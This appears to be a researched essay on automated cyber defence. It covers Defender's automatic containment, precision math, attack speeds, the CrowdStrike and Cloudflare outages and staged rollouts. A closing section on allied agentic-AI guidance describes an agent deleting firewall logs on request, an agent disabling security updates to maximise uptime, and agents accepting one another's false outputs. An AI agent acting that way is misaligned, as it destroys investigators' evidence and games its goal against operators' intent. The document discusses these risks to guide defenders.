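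Finally, reviewers need to learn which of their decisions were right, but they often find out about some mistakes much sooner than others. If a manager wrongly isolates a payroll server, staff will complain within minutes, but an intrusion the manager wrongly dismisses may stay hidden for months. Reviewers could then learn to fear interruptions more than missed attacks. Planted test cases and later checks of closed alerts can supply some of the missing feedback. Microsoft lets its current triage agent learn from analysts' feedback on email and collaboration alerts, but analysts do not learn from this whether they were right.

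Skill may decline when software does most of the work, although the evidence among security analysts is still thin. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners in which over-reliance was a central concern, but interviews cannot measure lost skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. None of these works followed analysts long enough to show their skills declining.

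In Microsoft's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than their colleagues. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their time on reported phishing emails. If so, the result is indirect evidence that recent practice matters more for this task than seniority. An agent that closes most of the emails would take that practice away. Badlani and Bansal recommend that analysts' queues include a representative sample of the alerts that software has already handled, so that analysts still see routine cases as well as the hardest ones.

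## Microsoft Defender's containment without prior approval

The manager with 120 requests had an hour to review them, but some intruders move from one machine to the next within minutes. Supporters of automatic containment argue that software should cut off a machine at once and let a person review the decision afterwards, because waiting can do more harm than isolating a machine by mistake. A user whose laptop is wrongly isolated loses some work until an analyst reconnects it, but an intruder using a laptop while the software waits for approval may steal data or reach other machines, and nobody can fully undo that.

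Containment without prior approval is better than waiting for a person when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the share of containments that are correct, *L* is the average extra harm from delaying containment of a real attack until a person approves it, and *C* is the average harm from a mistaken containment before someone reverses it. If 99% of containments are correct, waiting is better only if a mistaken containment does more than 99 times as much harm as the delay.

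If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, isolating it before a human approves is worthwhile when delay in a real attack would cost more than about $2 on average. If wrongly isolating a hospital server costs $500,000, that threshold rises to about $5,000. The formula assumes that the reviewer would catch every mistake, so it overstates the benefit of waiting.

Prior approval also requires someone to be on duty at all hours. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A bank can pay for that, but a small clinic usually can't, so an attack on the clinic at 2 a.m. would continue until staff arrived. Vakulov wants people to decide partly to protect organisations like the clinic, but under his rule those organisations could wait longest for a decision.

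*AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. Attackers used two zero-days to take full control of its ticketing system, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine to contain it, partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person. Software that could isolate the server after detection might have saved most of that time.

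### How attack disruption works

Microsoft added automatic attack disruption to its Defender security software in November 2022 and advertised it as stopping attacks "at machine speed". Defender combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls and restricts them.

Defender combines signals to identify attacks with enough confidence to act. A sign-in from an unfamiliar country may come from an employee on holiday, but it is hard to explain innocently if mass encryption of files follows. Defender analyzes these signals with several kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and graph models, which represent connections such as those between accounts and machines. Microsoft trains the models on telemetry, threat intelligence and its customers' past incidents.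 It tests new detectors in audit mode, where they normally record verdicts without acting on them, before releasing them in stages.

Defender has four main ways to restrict a device or an account:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Isolate device | Cuts a compromised machine off from most network traffic but keeps its connection to security services |
| Contain device | Blocks communication to and from a suspicious machine |
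| Disable user | Suspends the account, so its owner cannot sign in |
| Contain user | Leaves the account active but limits what it can do on machines that Defender protects |

With each of these actions, Defender allocates one of the scarce response resources, permission to keep something running. The human is on the loop if an analyst is watching, but at the clinic at 2 a.m. nobody can intervene until morning.

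### Exclusions, release and logs

According to Appel's *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR*, attack disruption is on by default once an organisation has the required products and settings. An organisation may therefore already be letting software contain attacks without prior approval, even if it has never discussed whether it should.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that administrators can exempt particular user accounts, device groups and IP addresses. A hospital could use this to keep Defender from isolating the machines that run its pharmacy. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. To turn off the whole feature, a customer has to open a support case and give a reason. Alerts then continue, but Defender takes no automatic action.

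Administrators can give a group of devices the automation level "Semi - require approval for all folders", under which repairs wait for a person's approval. However, Microsoft notes that attack disruption still acts without manual approval at this level, so an administrator who chose it to keep a human in the loop would not have one for containment. Exempting the group from automatic containment requires the level "No automated response", which also switches off other automated investigation and repair and leaves a person to act on alerts.

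After a containment, analysts can see which alerts led to it and what Defender did, and can release the device or re-enable the account. The log of past actions does not show whether a restriction is still in force, so Microsoft has added a separate view that does. Other software can undo a containment by accident. For example, a script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees might re-enable one that Defender has just disabled.

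Device isolation also has a time limit. This protects an organisation that doesn't notice a mistaken isolation, but it may also reconnect a machine that is still compromised. For the same reason, Microsoft warns analysts to finish investigating before they release a device. The power to undo an action is useful only to the extent that staff can quickly and fully restore what it interrupted.

### The QNET incident

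In August 2026 Microsoft published an account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Defender responded with device isolation, its newest containment action:

| Time | Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts | 0 |
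| 09:25:02 | Defender chooses to isolate the device | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The device is off the network | 128 |

Defender took 102 of the 128 seconds to reach its decision. It found no sign that the attacker had moved to other machines, so it isolated only that one machine. No QNET analyst acted during that time, and Microsoft observed no further malicious activity afterwards. The chief information officer of QNET's parent group said that staff could now concentrate on finding the cause instead of racing to contain the attack.

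The 128 seconds began with the alert, but the attack had started earlier. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, although a table in the same account gives the time as about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the attacker had between about one minute and 53 minutes before Defender issued the alert. Faster approval or isolation could not have shortened that period.

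Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person "could have been the difference" between an early containment and stolen credentials. But this is Microsoft's own account of an incident it chose to publish, and nobody ran a comparison in which a person approved the isolation. Microsoft also says the isolation prevented movement to other machines, although Defender detected no attempt at it. An analyst who approved the isolation five minutes later might have achieved the same result or been too late. The incident shows that Defender can isolate a machine in about two minutes, but it cannot be used to estimate *L*, the loss from waiting.

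Microsoft describes another attack on a company that had Defender on some of its domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts, and a rival product on others. Attack disruption saved the controllers running Defender, while the attackers encrypted the others. Microsoft is comparing its own product with a rival's, and the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from acting without approval and how much from better detection.

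A direct test would replay recorded attacks on a test network. In some runs the software would isolate machines at once, and in others it would wait for approval from an analyst who was also handling other alerts. Experimenters could then compare how far the attacker got. The runs would also need to include harmless activity that resembles an attack, because acting sooner would always look better if every attack were real.

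### Precision at poorly observed organisations

Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only when it reaches a threshold "maintained at 99% precision", which means that about one containment in 100 is a mistake. The error rate can still be much higher within a small group of devices.

Suppose Defender carries out 10,000 containments, of which 100 are wrong. Only 500 of the containments are at poorly observed organisations, but these include half of the mistakes:

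| | Well observed | Poorly observed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containments | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 10% | 1% |
| Precision | 99.5% | 90% | 99% |

A containment at a poorly observed organisation is about 19 times as likely to be a mistake, yet Microsoft's 99% claim would still be true. The difference could also change whether the software should act before a person approves. At 99% precision, acting first is better unless a mistake does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay. At 90%, the limit is nine times. If mistakenly isolating a clinic's server does 50 times as much harm as a delay, acting first is better at the overall precision of 99%, but waiting for a person is better at the clinic's own 90%.

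An auditor could easily miss this. A random sample of 100 containments would include about five from the poorly observed group, and those five would contain half a mistake on average. The auditor would do better to draw all 100 from that group, because the sample would then contain about ten mistakes.

The auditor would also need an independent way to decide which containments were mistakes. Microsoft classifies verdicts as right or wrong by combining machine-learning models, signals from its products and experts' judgements. The experts may catch many errors, but where telemetry is limited, the check could have the same gaps as the original decision.

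Precision also excludes attacks on which Defender never acts. Suppose 20 real attacks hit a group of charities, and Defender correctly contains five and misses 15. Its precision for the charities is 100%, although it stopped only a quarter of the attacks. Missed attacks may be more likely than wrongful containments at organisations with little telemetry, because Defender needs enough signals to identify an attack with confidence. Microsoft says that protection widens as a customer deploys more of its products, since some detections depend on signals from a particular product. Customers also need a qualifying paid subscription, though one is available for small businesses. Automatic containment may therefore help a clinic that has no night shift if it has good sensors, but do little otherwise.

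Attackers can also provoke the automation into disabling legitimate accounts, as Enriquez (2026) found in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a paper published by the training organisation SANS.

### How fast intruders spread

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time it takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). Its 2018 report gave an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes.

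If an analyst had taken five minutes to approve Defender's decision, the isolation at QNET would have finished about seven minutes after the alert instead of 128 seconds. If breakout time is also counted from the alert, an average intruder would still have been more than 20 minutes from breaking out. An intruder who needed only 27 seconds would have broken out before the isolation finished, with or without the approval step. Waiting for approval would have changed the result only for intruders who needed between about two and seven minutes.

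This comparison favours the analyst. Breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, but the 128 seconds started with an alert, which may have come much later. An intruder can also steal data without moving to another machine. Few organisations can count on approval within five minutes, as the 19 hours at the Dutch institute show.

AI may make breakout time a less useful measure. CrowdStrike is moving away from it, and its president, Michael Sentonas, told a conference in September that there was "no gap left to measure". A colleague, Adam Meyers, told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. In one attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after defences blocked its first attempt. It took another 17 minutes to extract protected passwords from a central server, so defenders still had time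 to act. The same attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations.

Other measurements range from seconds to hours because they cover different parts of an attack:

- Criminals who break into networks passed their access to a second group in a median of 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022, according to the security company Mandiant. They often install the second group's tools in advance, so the figure says little about how quickly an intruder spreads.
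- An AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy machines in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.
- In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 investigated, attackers took 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data.
- AI agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in just under ten hours, in another Unit 42 case that Abdullahi (2026) described in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*. Unit 42 thought the work would previously have taken weeks.

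All these companies sell security products or services, and their fastest cases make better publicity than their typical ones. Still, the evidence suggests that some attacks now move faster than any approval process, while many leave minutes or hours for a decision. People usually have longer to decide about repairs. The security company Rapid7 reported in October 2026 that attackers were exploiting high-severity flaws in an average of three days. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that 71% of exploitation in the same study began within a week of disclosure. Three days is a tight schedule for installing a patch, but it is enough time for a person to reorder a repair list.

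### British and American warnings

Government agencies have also warned that AI is speeding up attacks. On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. His reason was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

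Three weeks later, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using AI tools built for authorised security testing, which work quickly, search exhaustively and learn from failed attempts. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also found the tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. Noisy attacks suit automatic containment because they give the software plenty of evidence to act on.

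On 1 December the NCSC issued another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models completed the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. It advised putting fewer systems on the Internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching that quickly would leave much less time to debate a repair list than Rapid7's average of three days.

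The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The agency calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI said AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against US government bodies and infrastructure operators.

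The FBI recommends that organisations automate core containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and have staff review them afterwards. But the NCSC's David Chismon has warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The two positions are compatible if software is limited to a few well-tested actions, since an AI agent that plans its own defence can go wrong in far more ways.

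The FBI advises organisations to investigate suspicious Internet addresses before blocking them, because a cloud provider may have since reassigned an address to a harmless service. Blocking an address can also shut out the many subscribers who share it, as Cloudflare's data suggested. An employee whose laptop is taken offline can call the security team, but a stranger whose address is blocked may not know whom to ask. This is a good reason to treat blocking an address differently from taking a laptop offline, although software can do either in seconds.

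### Hutchins on "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that attacks have been automatic for decades and that AI did not suddenly bring them to machine speed. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected a tenth of the Internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes.

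Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a generative AI chatbot takes to answer "hello". He also argues that news coverage exaggerates how common AI attacks are. Reporters and security companies spent weeks discussing PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack. He thinks most criminals had not adopted generative AI, because they could already buy tools that worked well enough.

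The history is good evidence against vendors' claims that fast attacks are new, but it does not support prior approval. At SQL Slammer's early rate, the number of infected machines would grow about twelvefold while a manager spent 30 seconds on one request and, if enough vulnerable machines remained, about 34,000-fold in the 128 seconds that Defender took at QNET. Both a person and an automatic response of that kind would be too late against such a worm, and only protection already in place would help. Hutchins's main point is that prevention matters more than fast reaction, and that the defences that work are neither new nor dependent on AI.

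AI agents do differ from the old worms in one respect. SQL Slammer repeated the same steps on every machine, so closing the flaw stopped it, but the agent in Argentina tried another route when the first one failed. A single preventive measure may therefore be less effective against an agent than against a worm, so defenders need several.

Hutchins's claim about adoption has held up less well than the history. In October Rapid7 agreed that people still drove most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers' use of AI agents lagged behind the technology. But by then, with more than two months of the year left, CrowdStrike's staff had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The British and American warnings came after that. These reports are consistent with AI attacks rising rapidly from a low base and remaining a minority, but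 an increasingly important one.

On prevention, many of the people who warn about AI agree with Hutchins. The NCSC says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* found that AI had cut parts of an attack "from days to minutes" but that none of the methods were new (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). Microsoft draws a different lesson and urges defenders to invest in AI to match attackers' speed. Yet it also says that most of what its own simulated attacks exploit has nothing to do with AI. The main failure is "too much standing access", meaning permissions that people and programs always hold, even when they don't need them.

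Prevention is harder against zero-days, such as the two that attackers used at the Dutch institute. But an organisation can keep a vulnerable system off the public Internet, separate it from other systems and restrict what its accounts can reach. These measures reduce *L*, the loss from waiting for a person. For example, a ten-minute wait for approval does little harm if an intruder on a clinic's reception computer can reach only the appointment book. The clinic has a much stronger reason to let software disconnect the computer at once if the intruder can reach every patient record.

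## The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

When Defender isolates a laptop by mistake, it interrupts one person's work, but a faulty update to security software can affect every machine that receives it. Vendors often send such updates to all their customers at once to keep up with new attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In December 2025 Cloudflare took down part of its own network while improving its defences against a newly disclosed flaw. Neither failure involved an attacker, but both cascaded because hospitals, airlines and websites depended on the software that failed.

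### CrowdStrike's missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole computer. The company updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the code to its own machines first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent "Rapid Response Content", which defines the patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for, to all customers at once, and they could not delay it.

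CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these content updates caused the crash. In February 2024 the company had added a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The company's tests also used a wildcard there, so they did not reveal the mismatch.

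On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. An automated check called the Content Validator passed the pattern on the basis that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definition specified. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike sent out the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows Devices* (Doan and Day, 2024).

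CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations, intended to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so it was not a response to an emergency. The company released the patterns without further testing because it trusted the validator, the new type had passed a stress test in March, and four earlier patterns had worked.

### Repairing machines by hand

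Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it. Some crashed machines picked up the correction when they restarted, but others kept crashing. Someone had to go to each of those, start it in a restricted mode, enter a disk-encryption key if necessary, and delete the faulty file. Repair crews were scarce, so organisations had to decide which machines to visit first.

ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in rural North Carolina, has published a detailed account of its choices in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but 729 needed hands-on repair. Staff first reported crashes at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike withdrew the update. The executive on call did not hear about them until 3:40, and the main command centre opened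 at 5:30.

ECU Health already had a table for ranking computer faults by urgency and by how many people they affected. A critical fault had the highest priority if it affected a whole hospital or several users. A critical fault that affected a single user had high priority if it affected patient care and medium priority if it did not. During the outage, managers sent staff where the most workstations had failed and where slow repairs were most likely to delay care.

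ECU Health's clinical informatics team, which links medical and technical staff, called the manager or charge nurse of every unit. The team asked them to report crashed computers and later put sticky notes on the ones already reported. A computer that cannot start sends no telemetry, so a ranking based only on incoming records could have overlooked the worst-hit units. Calling every unit also meant that help did not depend on which units complained first.

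ECU Health was assessing its own work, and it did not test whether repairing systems in a different order would have served patients better. Luck also helped, because the update arrived when few people were using the patient-records system, and enough of that system's servers were unaffected to keep it running. Dennis and colleagues note that larger health organisations can usually mobilise staff faster than smaller ones, which may widen existing gaps in care. ECU Health could send its informaticists to help with repairs, but a small clinic may have no staff to spare for this.

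For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the Internet-facing systems of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruption at 759. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly supported patient care, including access to medical scans and fetal monitoring. About 58% of the affected services recovered within six hours, but 8% were out for more than 48.

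The timing makes CrowdStrike the likely cause of most of these failures. The interfaces that hospitals use to share records had 128 failures that day, compared with about six a day in the two weeks before. The study covered only hospitals that used one company's records software and did not compare hospitals by size, so it cannot show whether small hospitals recovered later than large ones. Tully and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no American public body or trade association could monitor such failures nationally in near real time. Anyone trying to send repair crews to the hospitals in greatest need would have had no reliable list of them.

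Delta recovered noticeably later than other airlines. American Airlines had largely recovered by the evening of 19 July, whereas Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled 1,160 flights the following Monday, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200. Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and had relatively few cancellations, according to KQED.

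The update disabled about 60% of Delta's most critical systems, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Staff had to repair each system by hand, but that was only part of the delay. Delta said the system for getting a full crew to every flight needed the most time and manual work. One crew-tracking tool could not process all the changes the shutdown had caused, and each further cancellation would have added more. Extra repair crews might not have cleared this backlog, and ranking repairs by the number of crashed computers would have missed it. Managers also needed to know which systems the rest of the airline depended on.

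### React2Shell and Cloudflare's emergency changes

React is free software that developers use to build websites. One of its features lets a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server, which decodes the request. React2Shell was a flaw in that decoding. An attacker could make the server run their code by sending a single specially written request, without logging in.

A researcher reported the React2Shell flaw on 29 November 2025, and React (2025) disclosed it on 3 December with the maximum severity score of 10.0. React published a fix the same day, so the flaw was not strictly a zero-day, but websites remained vulnerable until their owners installed the fix. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within hours. Some had links to Chinese state interests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*.

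Cloudflare's web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a customer's website and blocks those that look like attacks. After a warning from security partners, Cloudflare added rules against React2Shell for both free and paying customers on 2 December, the day before disclosure (Cloudflare, 2025). But the firewall read at most the first 128 kilobytes of a request, and less on some plans, while React applications commonly accept requests of up to a megabyte. An attacker might therefore hide malicious code beyond the part it read.

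On 5 December engineers began raising the limit to one megabyte, using Cloudflare's gradual deployment system. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They did this through a different system, which sends settings to Cloudflare's entire network within seconds.

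According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers followed a standard procedure and used a "killswitch", a control for quickly disabling a firewall rule. Nobody had ever used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then failed because it looked for results that the skipped rule had not produced. The error had gone unnoticed in the code for years.

Affected websites returned an error page to almost every request. The fault occurred only on sites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software and its main set of protective rules, but these accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back by 09:12, about 25 minutes after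 the failure began.

The larger limit may have stopped few attacks. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* shows that 99% of the requests that triggered its React2Shell rules were no bigger than 66.5 kilobytes, well within the old limit for its largest customers. But the rules can recognise an attack only in the part of a request that the firewall reads, so attacks hidden further in would be missing from these figures.

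### "Fail Small" in 2026

Cloudflare had a longer outage less than three weeks earlier, on 18 November. Its bot-detection model uses a file that software regenerates every few minutes and sends to the whole network. A change to database permissions doubled the file's size, pushing it over a limit in the program that read it. The program crashed, and core traffic took about three hours to recover, according to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Engineers chose to make the December change, but nobody approved this file before it went out. Both faults spread across the whole network before anyone could notice them.

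Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan called "Fail Small" to prevent similar outages. The company already released new software in stages, beginning with its employees' traffic, and automatically reversed a release if monitoring showed a problem. It promised to extend this process to changes in settings by the end of March 2026. It also promised to give staff faster emergency access to their tools. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls had kept some employees out of systems they needed to repair.

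Before the plan was complete, part of it caused another outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of Internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks how to reach them. Staff had removed these blocks by hand when customers asked. To make removal safer, engineers wrote a program to find and delete the blocks awaiting removal. Its query left one value blank, so the database interface returned every block rather than only those awaiting removal.

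Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the program withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Full recovery took just over six hours from the start of the outage. The other customers were unaffected because the program worked through the blocks gradually. This outage is better evidence for Vakulov's side than the December one. An employee handling one customer's request at a time would probably not have started deleting everyone's addresses, and an employee had to stop the program because Cloudflare had not yet finished the system's automatic safeguards.

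Cloudflare declared the plan complete on 1 May 2026 in *Code Orange* (2026). A new system, Snapstone, now releases settings in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. A program that receives a file it cannot read should keep using the last good one. Cloudflare also created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it in a drill with more than 200 employees.

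In Cloudflare's own judgement, this work would have prevented the November and December outages. That is plausible, since both faults produced obvious errors almost at once. The coverage is incomplete, however. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its settings no longer reach the whole network instantly. It also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and is still extending this scheme to other systems.

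### What approval could have caught

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the faulty change | Gather data on possible new attacks | Turn off an internal testing tool |
| Check before release | Automated validator | Engineers following a standard procedure |
| Age of the hidden fault | About five months | Many years |
| Time until withdrawal | 78 minutes | 24 minutes |
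| Recovery after withdrawal | Hours to days, partly by hand | About one minute |

People were in the loop at Cloudflare and still caused the outage. A second engineer asked to approve the change would probably have agreed to it, because the tool was unnecessary, the procedure was familiar and the error was in old code that nobody was looking at. A reviewer at CrowdStrike would also have struggled to find the error, because the new pattern matched its written definition. Only a comparison with the sensor's code or a test on a real machine would have revealed the missing value.

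In a staged release, the vendor sends a change to a small group of customers, checks that their machines still work, and continues only if they do. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. This method works whether a person or a program decided to make the change, and nobody has to predict where the fault lies.

Automatic rollback saves the time people would spend diagnosing a fault. Cloudflare's staff took 21 minutes to reverse the December change after they declared an incident. But rollback helps only if the affected machines can still receive instructions. Cloudflare's servers still could, so the correction reached them almost as fast as the fault, which had spread in seconds through the same system. Many of CrowdStrike's customers had machines that could not stay running, and releasing the update to a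 small group first would have helped them far more than a fast reversal.

CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment for its content updates and a check that stops the sensor from reading beyond the end of the list. How well staging works depends on what the vendor monitors. It will quickly reveal a crash, but it may not reveal that a new rule blocks a few legitimate visitors, particularly if they have no easy way to complain.

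### Who waits for protection

The main objection to staging is that it leaves the last customers exposed longest during a live attack. Between 3 and 11 December, requests matched Cloudflare's rules against the React2Shell flaw 582 million times. Many carried the names of security companies' scanners, so not all were attacks, but a vendor that took a day to release the rules in stages would have left many websites open to real attacks.

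Suppose a vendor with 10,000 customers protects 100 of them immediately, 900 after one hour and the other 9,000 after two. Compared with an immediate release to everyone, this adds 900 × 1 + 9,000 × 2 = 18,900 customer-hours without protection. If attackers break into one in 10,000 unprotected customers each hour, the delay causes about 1.9 extra break-ins.

If one update in 1,000 caused an outage for every customer who received it, and the vendor noticed within the first hour, staging would spare 9,900 customers an outage once in every 1,000 releases, or an average of 9.9 outages per release. Staging would then be the better choice unless a break-in does more than about five times as much harm as an outage.

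A break-in could easily do that much harm, so hour-long stages may be too slow. Ten-minute stages would reduce the extra break-ins to about 0.3, and a break-in would then have to be about 31 times as harmful as an outage to justify releasing the update to everyone at once. Ten minutes would probably have been enough to catch both faults, because Cloudflare's alerts came within three minutes and CrowdStrike's update crashed a machine the next time Windows reported an exchange of data between programs.

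The objection also barely applies to the two changes that failed, because CrowdStrike's update was routine and turning off Cloudflare's testing tool protected nobody. Cloudflare had sent its blocking rules to all customers three days earlier. A vendor can therefore keep instant release for a few urgent protections and release everything else in stages. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change its network almost instantly.

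Someone must still decide which customers receive updates first. When Cloudflare updates the service that runs customers' own programs on its network, it now starts with free customers and moves more slowly with the most critical groups. A charity on the free plan would therefore be among the first affected by a faulty update, but it might also get new protection sooner than a bank on an expensive plan. This order makes commercial sense and limits damage to critical services, but it does not account for which customers attackers are targeting.

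Free customers can also be a poor test group. When Cloudflare raised the firewall's inspection limit to one megabyte for everyone, false alarms surged for paying customers but not for free ones, according to Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025). The company kept the new limit on free plans but restored the old limits on paid plans, where customers can ask for the higher one. The December fault, too, affected only sites with the set of rules that Cloudflare provides to paying customers. A first stage limited to free customers would probably have revealed neither problem. A small random sample from every kind of customer would be a better test and share the risk more fairly.

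CrowdStrike now lets customers decide when and where to install content updates, so a hospital can update its office computers before those on its wards. This spreads the risks of a faulty update and a delayed one within one organisation, and the hospital knows better than CrowdStrike how a crash would affect its patients. But a clinic without security staff will probably keep the default setting, leaving the choice to CrowdStrike. And if every customer chose to update last, the vendor would have no customers to test the update on.

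## British and allied guidance on autonomous cyber defence

After their outages, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each decided which changes could still reach every customer at once. In 2026 government agencies considered a similar question about what actions an AI agent may take on a live network before a person approves them. An AI agent is software that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and uses other programs to carry them out. Britain's NCSC helped to write allied guidance on agents in May and published a plan for a national "Cyber Shield" of defensive agents in July. In September it explained why defenders could not yet rely on such agents.

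### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers agents for any purpose but focuses on those built on large language models. It therefore applies less to Microsoft Defender, which picks from a short list of containment actions, than to an agent that plans its own response to an attack.

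The agencies sort the risks into five categories and give a scenario for each:

| Risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, so an attacker who takes over one of its tools can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker can keep using access that needed a fresh check |
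| Behaviour | An update agent obeys a request to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and deletes them |
| Structural | Agents pass an unclear task back and forth, strain the system and accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can establish which one caused the mistake |

The deleted logs would matter most during an incident, because investigators use them to trace an intruder. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs before an agent carries it out. They also warn that an agent can meet its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts.

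The agencies' basic rule is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, including actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They must also rate each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and decide who is accountable for mistakes.

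The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, a person must also approve. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, in which agents challenged one another's verdicts, is some evidence that such cross-checks catch mistakes. But agents that search the same incomplete logs could all miss the same attack.

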